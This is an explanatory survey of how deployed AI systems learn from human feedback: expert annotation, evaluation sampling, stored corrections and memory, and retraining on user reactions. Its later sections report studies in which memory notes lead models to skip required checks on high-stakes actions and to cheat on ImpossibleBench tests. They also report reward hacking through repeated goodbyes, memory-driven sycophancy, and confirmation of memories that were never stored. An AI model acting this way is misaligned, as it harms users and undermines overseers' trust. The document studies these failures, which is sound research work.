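Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system of this kind at Airbnb. The "agents" are human support staff. When a customer writes, the system searches a collection of policies, guides and past cases, and a language model uses what it finds to draft two replies. The support agent sees the drafts in random order and then does four things:

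1. They pick the better draft and mark it as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. They decide whether to use it and write down why.
3. They rate the relevance of the documents that the system retrieved.
4. They add any missing knowledge, such as a policy they relied on that the system had not found.

The first two steps mainly help train the model that writes replies, and the other two help train the models that find and rank documents. Suppose both drafts quote an outdated refund policy. A preference would show only that one draft was better written, while the fourth step shows which document the system should have found. (A system could also store such a correction and reuse it without retraining.)

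A human reviewer and a language model then compare the annotations with the reply the support agent sent. They look for contradictions, such as when an agent preferred draft A but sent draft B, or called a cancellation policy irrelevant and then advised the customer to follow it. Software filters out doubtful examples, retrains the models on the rest and tests them on a curated set of cases. The retrained models then draft replies for the support staff, and the cycle starts again.

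### Results of the pilot

Forty support agents took part while serving US customers through a messaging channel where a reply within hours was acceptable. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day, alongside their usual work. Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on these annotations with the existing models and with models trained on offline annotations of old logs and simulated cases.

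| Measure | Existing models | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's citations and a person's | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

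People preferred the new system's replies to the old one's by 60% to 33%, and support agents' adoption of the drafts rose by 4.5%. Updates took weeks with live annotation, down from three months with offline annotation.

Live annotations gave better results on every measure, but offline annotations alone produced 40% to 70% of each gain. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which favours the models trained on them. AI judges scored helpfulness, and they agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time.

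The filtering may matter as much as the live setting. When Zhao and colleagues turned off the language model that screened the annotations, both retrieval measures and the citation score fell to exactly the levels reached with offline annotations.

The pilot also showed why it helps to ask agents both which draft is better and whether they would use it, since an agent can like the wording of a reply they wouldn't send. Training on clear preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

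### Which cases experts should review

A busy product generates far more output than its experts can read. A random sample is best for measuring how often the system fails, but the system can learn more per label from uncertain or disputed cases. An expert should review every case where a mistake could do serious harm, even if the review adds little to measurement or learning.

Developers make a mistake when they use a sample chosen for one of these purposes to serve another. Suppose a support system sends 10,000 replies in a week, and complaints and automatic checks flag 500 of them. Of the flagged replies, 200 are wrong (40%). Of the other 9,500, 190 are wrong (2%). The true error rate is 3.9% (390 in 10,000), but experts who review only flagged replies will see a rate of 40% and miss 190 errors. If the team then tightens its checks to flag only the 250 most suspicious replies, the error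 rate among flagged replies may rise to 60% even if the system has not changed.

The solution is to sample both groups and weight each by its size. If experts review 200 flagged and 200 unflagged replies and find 80 and 4 errors, the raw rate is 84 in 400, or 21%. The weighted rate is correct:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

This estimate is still imprecise because it depends heavily on those 4 errors. With 4 errors in 200 replies, the true error rate among unflagged replies could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about checking labels written by a language model, where false alarms are easy to count because they sit in a small flagged group, while misses are scattered through a large unflagged one. In this example, the most precise measurement would come from splitting the 400 reviews into about 60 flagged replies and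 340 unflagged ones, whereas most teams would instinctively review mostly flagged ones.

Reviewing more cases does not correct a skewed sample. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average was known. They made rejected responses about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. The estimate stayed biased as the sample grew, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

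The error can be large in practice. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled risky passages from a corpus of Pali texts. A panel of AI judges found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, or 2.9% after weighting the results to represent the whole corpus.

Pinterest estimates every day how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the system oversamples widely viewed and high-risk posts, then weights the results to correct for each post's chance of selection. A language model labels the posts, and experts check its accuracy. If the measured rate jumps, experts review the posts that contributed most to the jump before the team accepts it as real. This review is necessary because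 violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false.

Expert-reviewed cases can also become tests. Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, a product guide, shows how an expert can open the record of a live interaction, add the correct answer and save both as a test case for future versions. Developers can use these cases to check whether an old fault has returned, but they can't use them to measure how common faults are unless the cases are a random sample.

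### Choosing cases to learn from

Active learning means selecting the cases a system would learn most from. A simple method is to select the cases where the system's predictions are least certain. A prediction can be uncertain because the system hasn't learned what experts think, or because the experts disagree with each other. If half of a company's support agents would grant a goodwill refund and half wouldn't, asking another ten will mostly confirm the split.

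*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a statistical model. The model counts an AI judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adds real labels as they arrive. Lail tested it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Each method chose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels. Choosing pairs by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, and most teams could start with that.

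The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. In a separate experiment with loaded dice, its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had a weak hint, even though its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

### Criteria drift

All of this assumes that experts know what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

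Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns.

Changes like this are hard to judge from outside. The participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. Refusing to change can also be a problem. One participant twice failed an output they thought was acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

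Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and new cases keep coming in during real use. Each participant had only one session of up to 40 minutes, so some of the drift may have come from people getting used to the task.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether expert ratings stay stable over weeks. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher unknowingly rated one idea in both rounds. Scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and agreement between the two ratings was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect). One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed noise. The weight researchers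 gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first ratings and had it select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted the change in each person's score for the repeated idea. Although the study's title refers to drift, the results are better evidence that expert ratings are noisy than that standards moved in one direction. They also don't contradict Shankar and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues gave participants a list of criteria they couldn't extend.

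### Rubrics and automated judges

Suppose that in March, experts pass any refund reply that states the right amount. By June, after reading hundreds of curt drafts, they also expect an apology, so they would now fail some of the replies they passed in March. An AI judge calibrated on the March labels will keep passing replies without an apology, and its agreement with the experts will fall even though the judge has not changed.

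Teams can detect changes in experts' standards by mixing some old cases into each new batch, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If experts fail replies they previously passed, the old cases need regrading before anyone uses their labels to train or test a judge.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Google's Gemma and 32.2% with Meta's Llama.

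The judge can also drift while the experts stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge with a newer version of the same model changed its scores, and that the size and direction of the change varied between domains. In *Who Drifted* (2026), giving the same judge a stricter prompt lowered its scores for four of the five qualities it rated on one dataset. A team that changes its judge and its product in the same week won't know which change caused a drop in scores.

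Several AI judges cannot check one another either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Expert labels can correct a judge's average score if they show how often it makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

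true share of good replies = (share the judge passes + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of bad replies that it fails. A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 passes 60% of replies when half of them are good, and 78% when the system improves until 80% are good. The pass rate therefore rises by only 18 points when the real improvement is 30. The formula recovers the true figures.

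The correction needs more labels than teams might expect. If experts label 100 good and 100 bad replies to estimate q₁ and q₀, the 95% interval around that corrected figure of 80% is about 17 points wide, no matter how many replies the judge scores.

It also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new replies as on the labelled ones, so disputed cases are a poor basis for calibration. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 67% of an automated rater's positive labels were correct in a set of hard cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample under the same conditions.

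### When experts disagree

Experts often give different verdicts, though Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met specific medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise. Retraining or removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore have done little to reduce this variation.

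The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Experts doing live work can often look up missing facts or ask the customer, which a person labelling old logs can't do.

How much experts agree also depends on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. An automated judge can't reliably match expert opinion on a quality that experts disagree about, so teams should keep each expert's vote as well as the majority verdict.

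### What annotation costs

Experts who annotate live work have less time for the work itself. In the Airbnb study, the median times for the four steps add up to just under six minutes per case. The averages add up to almost 16 minutes because some cases took very long. At 11 cases a day, each person would spend between one and three hours annotating. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that annotators stayed about as productive as their coworkers. The annotators may have spent some of the recorded time on reading they would have done anyway, or on other tasks while the annotation window was open.

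Support agents have a customer waiting, so Zhao and colleagues used about 2,000 cases to test whether agents could annotate after replying. Delay made no significant difference to the first three annotation steps. For missing knowledge, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of immediate annotations and 63.9% of delayed ones, presumably because people forget what they looked up. Most of that gap came from the AI reviewer; human reviewers' agreement fell only from 76.8% to 70.3%. The team recommends recording missing knowledge immediately where customers can wait, and leaving the other annotations until later.

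The pilot was too short to show whether annotators would tire and become careless. Zhao and colleagues suggest making most feedback optional, with "skip" as the default. That would save time, but the answers could be skewed in the same way as thumbs-up ratings. They propose asking for feedback mainly on uncertain or disputed cases and reweighting the answers. Reweighting works only if the team can estimate how likely each case was to receive feedback.

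## Storing corrections without retraining the model

Zhao and colleagues needed weeks to turn support agents' annotations into new weights. A system can use a correction much sooner by saving it as text and adding that text to the model's input when a similar task comes up. This changes the model's output without changing its weights.

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant to prepare a quarterly return for a company whose fiscal year ends on 30 June. The assistant treats January to March as the first quarter. The accountant replies, "Use the fiscal year-end date for quarterly returns," and the assistant changes the first quarter to July through September.

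A correction that exists only in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A memory store keeps notes about a user or project between conversations. A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents, so the system can find a correction stored there whenever someone asks about something similar. Standing instructions are added to the start of every request, so a rule placed there can reach every user at once. Many products combine these methods, for example by searching a memory store and adding the best matches to the instructions.

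### One correction, step by step

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a system that turns users' corrections to coding agents into lasting rules. Its steps would handle the accountant's correction as follows:

1. Extract the rule. A language model checks whether the message contains a correction worth keeping and works out what the user wants.
2. Decide the scope. The rule might apply to this return, this company or every client, and it may have exceptions. US payroll tax returns, for example, follow calendar quarters whatever the company's financial year. If the scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive.
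3. Resolve conflicts. If an older rule calls for calendar quarters, the system can revise it, replace it or give each rule its own conditions. It deletes a requirement only if the user has explicitly withdrawn it.
4. Store the rule. Where possible, the system also writes a check, such as whether the first quarter starts the day after the financial year ends.
5. Retrieve it. When the next return comes up, the system selects the rules that apply.
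6. Apply it. The model sees the rule with the request, and the system runs the check on the draft and asks for a revision if the draft fails.

A faulty check could enforce the wrong rule, so TellOnce tests each check before using it. A model writes some examples that follow the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. A second model call labels the examples without access to the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if these labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

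### Learning from edits and experts' comments

Many users fix a draft without stating the rule behind their changes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called PRELUDE for inferring preferences from such edits, and an algorithm called CIPHER that does so. After a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain it, then stores that preference with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the one or five most similar earlier documents and uses the preferences stored with them to write the next draft.

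GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds. Its preferences depended on the type of document, which the assistant was not told. For Wikipedia pages, for example, it preferred bullet points. The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails.

Two simpler methods that learned a single preference for all documents led to 20% and 35% more editing of summaries than no learning at all. A preference for bullet points, for example, is useful for an encyclopedia page but harmful for a children's story. In a small human evaluation, seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the best rival method, and a majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs.

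The software company Databricks instead uses experts' written comments to correct its Knowledge Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents. In an example from *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, which describes the method, the assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the company's staff use. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The assistant stores the comment and retrieves it for later database questions, but not for a question about charts.

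The assistant also has to select which of its parts should use the comment, a problem Databricks calls assignment. If only the part that writes answers uses it, the search may still return documents about the wrong database, so the assistant changes its search query too.

With up to 32 comments, adherence to the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on new questions about Databricks' own documentation. Completeness, measured against reference answers, rose by 12 percentage points. AI judges scored the answers, and Databricks wrote the comments from the same expectations used to score adherence. The test is good evidence that a few clear comments can improve answers to new questions, but it does not show how well the method works when comments are vague or experts disagree.

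### Playbooks revised from experience

Standing instructions can also grow into a long playbook. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that builds such a playbook with three copies of a model. The first attempts tasks, the second examines what went right or wrong, and the third writes the lessons as short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook, where each has counters for how often it helped or misled the model.

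Storing notes as separate entries protects against a failure called context collapse, in which a model rewrites its notes and loses most of their content. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had a model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

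On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps, ACE raised the average score of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5%, using only the results of running the model's code as feedback. Results were less consistent without such feedback. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE was given the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it wasn't. On a second financial task, which required calculations, accuracy improved either way. A wrong label doesn't trigger an error message as a program crash does, and any false lesson ACE draws from it stays in the playbook.

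*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further by having the system revise how it writes playbooks as well as what they contain. The playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and training was 13.6 times as fast as with ACE.

### How well memory systems learn over time

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems improve as feedback builds up, whereas most tests of memory measure whether a system can recall a fact from a long conversation. It combined 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative writing tasks, and used four-fifths of the cases for learning. A language model played the user and commented on each answer. The systems stored these comments and were then tested on new cases.

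Three specialised memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, did not consistently beat plain retrieval, which searches old conversations for relevant passages. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did better with no memory than with any of the memory systems. Scores also fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated, especially on academic and legal tasks.

Ai and colleagues suggest that these memory systems store feedback as if it were a fact about the world. For example, a system might record that the user said the summary was too long, when the useful lesson is to write shorter summaries. The systems did beat simple keyword retrieval on one dataset of questions about long conversations, the kind of task they were designed for.

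MemoryOS was also slow, usually taking more than 17 seconds per case to store its input, and Mem0 could not process the longest inputs in a reasonable time. The main experiments used a small model with 8 billion parameters and feedback on answers it had given without memory, so they don't establish how well a stronger model would learn from its own users.

### Comparison with changing the weights

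| | Stored correction | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Next reply, or a few turns later | Hours to months |
| Reversal | Edit or delete one entry | Restore an earlier checkpoint, which also removes other changes made since |
| Inspection | People can read the rule, but its effects still need testing | No readable list of what the model learned |
| Scope | One user, one project or everyone | Usually everyone, because separate weights for each user are costly |
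| Cost per request | More text to read, and often extra model calls | No added text |

CIPHER doubled the number of tokens used for summaries and increased it by about a third for emails. ACE's long playbooks also add tokens, but they change little between requests, so a provider can cache and reuse much of the processing. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which reduced the input bill by 82.6%.

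Deleting a rule is easy, but it doesn't correct returns the accountant has already filed. The system may also have copied the rule into other notes.

Another reason to leave the weights unchanged, according to Gao and colleagues, is that retraining a model for each user could invalidate the safety tests it passed before release. But those tests may not cover the model's behaviour with a particular set of stored notes either, because a note can make a model act in ways it almost never would without one.

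### When the model has the rule but breaks it

Zhou and colleagues measured how often models follow stored corrections. They took 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents and built 19 tasks with 29 checks of that person's preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the model received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
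| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Retrieval failures explain at most part of the problem. Mem0 supplied up to five old corrections per task and may have missed the right one, but it also had to work from records of past conversations, while the other conditions used rules that people had written out clearly. Even when the models were shown every rule, they broke nearly half of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan but failed to apply it during the task, while others prioritized finishing the task over following the rule.

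Checks also helped in a larger experiment with simulated users. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna violated at least one preference in 49.8% of rounds when it received the relevant rules as text, and in 34.7% when TellOnce also checked its work. Its task scores barely changed. The comparison did not control for the extra computation the checks required.

### Rules that are too broad

Suppose 30% of the accountant's quarterly returns are payroll returns. If the system stores the rule without the payroll exception and the model follows it perfectly, 30% of the returns will be wrong. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) calls this error write-time overgeneralisation, because the note is already too broad when the system saves it. A model can also overgeneralise when it reads a note, by applying an accurately worded rule to a case the rule doesn't cover.

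In one experiment, models carried out small coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me," and the model then wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93% were rated as giving broader permission than the user had given.

Later, the models faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding tasks, but they affected everyday tasks about as much.

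Better note-taking would not fully solve this. The models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they received the original conversation instead of a note. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how much harm it caused, so a person reviewing the notes could miss the dangerous ones. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke failures and loaded every note automatically, so these rates do not estimate how often models would act unsafely in ordinary use.

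Notes about working methods can also lead a model to misbehave on later tasks. Models first correctly repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes about it. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by violating the specification, these notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

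### Rules that go out of date

Changes are easy to detect when the user announces them, but a stored note can also become wrong without anyone saying so. For example, the accountant might mention that the company now closes its books in December, like its new owner. The rule about quarterly returns would still hold, but a stored note that the financial year ends on 30 June would be wrong.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The model must say whether the user still cycles, respond to a request for a bike maintenance plan that assumes they ride every day, and plan their commute from a prompt that mentions neither fact. A search for memories about commuting will easily find the cycling but may miss the broken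 leg.

The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from early 2026, so later ones may do better. Models often retrieved the new information but then ignored it in their advice, or accepted a false assumption in the question.

### Memory that makes a model more agreeable

A stored profile can also make a model more likely to side with the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, both with and without each student's history. A memory profile made overly agreeable advice 45% more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more likely from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more likely from GPT-4.1 Mini. Profiles made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4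 Scout, though full conversation histories made Llama more agreeable.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how user profiles affect inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that a model should correct or doubt. The study gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the increase did not come simply from adding a profile. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

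*OP-Bench* (2026) describes another form of agreement, possible only in systems with memory, in which the assistant confirms a memory it never stored.

Memory can also make a model's judgments less accurate. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. The resulting notes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss errors in 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. Other users described being harmed by feedback that had failed to point out mistakes, and the notes from those conversations made Claude Opus 4.7 report flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In both cases, the model applied a request made in one situation when judging unrelated work.

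Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting user profiles when a task calls for factual correction. A system that did this would need to store personal details separately from working rules. For example, an accountant's AI assistant would still need a rule about fiscal quarters when checking a return for errors.

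## Retraining successive versions on ratings and user behaviour

A stored correction affects a model only while the system keeps adding it to the input. Developers can instead change the model for everyone by retraining its weights on users' reactions to the current version. They then release the new version and collect reactions to it for the next round. Each round usually takes weeks. Meta has described two such systems. It trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emojis that users gave its messages, and it built 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI chat characters.

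### Choosing a signal

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a user reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to whether people kept using the product. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but Meta AI has enough traffic to make up for that.

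Thumbs-up ratings were the main alternative to hearts. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. This is weak evidence that more hearts would make people stay, because people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

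The link is also tiny at realistic rates. The model most strongly optimised for hearts in the study raised the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the 10-point figure also refers to a share of messages, that rise would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of staying.

### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a message would receive a heart. They used one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's message, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Messages with hearts made up 10% of the examples, about 100 times their natural share. A 0 usually meant only that the user hadn't reacted. On later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without in about 85% of comparisons.

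Each heart applies to a single message, while a conventional reward model learns from pairs of answers. To test how much this matters, the team took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a classifier on the rest. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than a model trained on the full pairs.

P[Love] also predicted how whole versions would perform. The team averaged its scores on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chat model, and compared these averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, high enough for Meta to use the score to block a release that would probably earn fewer hearts. With only ten versions, though, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8. None of the ten had been trained to raise the score, so the result doesn't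 show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained on it.

### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. One came from P[Love], and the other two came from models of annotators' judgments about helpfulness and safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chat model wrote four answers to each prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and training made that answer more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

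Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Only the weight on Love changed:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
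| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains were about 97 (10%) and 280 (28%) extra hearts per million messages, on top of 1,000. The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one could be between about 1% and 19%.

The paper states that the models maintained helpfulness and safety, but its figures show losses in both. It describes the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful, not percentages. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time. These losses are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error for them or for the safety figures.

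Some conflict with safety was predictable, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they kept them and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### The assistant that kept saying goodbye

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chat model learned to say goodbye more often. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version answered each message with a warm farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

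This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Han and colleagues saw it only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version still nearly tripled its use of "bye", so the lower weight reduced the behaviour without removing it.

They suggest rewarding Love only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. In the experiment, answers to the Love prompts were not scored on helpfulness, so a misplaced goodbye could earn a high score.

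Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and the team concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

The Love experiment covers one round of training. CharacterFlywheel, the system that Nie and colleagues describe, repeated the whole cycle many times:

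1. Filter. Software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety concerns.
2. Sample. It discards near-duplicates and balances the rest. At least 10% of the samples must be opening exchanges, for example, and no character may supply more than 3%.
3. Annotate. Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
4. Train the reward models. Some predict the annotators' choices, and others predict users' behaviour, such as whether they will continue the conversation.
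5. Train the chat model. It first imitates the best-scoring of several candidate replies, then learns from a small set of comparisons that fix urgent faults, and finally goes through reinforcement learning.
6. Test it offline. The team compares the new version with the last one and checks for faults such as preachiness.
7. Run an A/B test. The test compares the new version with the current one for a week. Conversations with the released version then supply data for the next.

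The paper's introduction gives the project's end date as September 2025, but its abstract and results section give April 2025. April is more likely, because the listed releases run from March 2024 to 25 March 2025. The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed at intervals of about three to six weeks.

The A/B tests used two measures:

breadth = average, over all users, of the share of periods in which they engaged

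depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

The eight versions released after launch had these results, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's, on users' conversations and on internal testers' conversations:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, users | Preferred, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
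| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

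Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and, in a different version, up to 19.4% in depth. They also write in the introduction that all seven improved on both measures, but version 8's breadth fell slightly, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved on both. The tests are still good evidence that the company could keep raising engagement over several rounds.

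Some of these gains came from new image features rather than from learning from feedback. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as that version's whole gain. Version 10's gain came mainly from letting the model send images without being asked.

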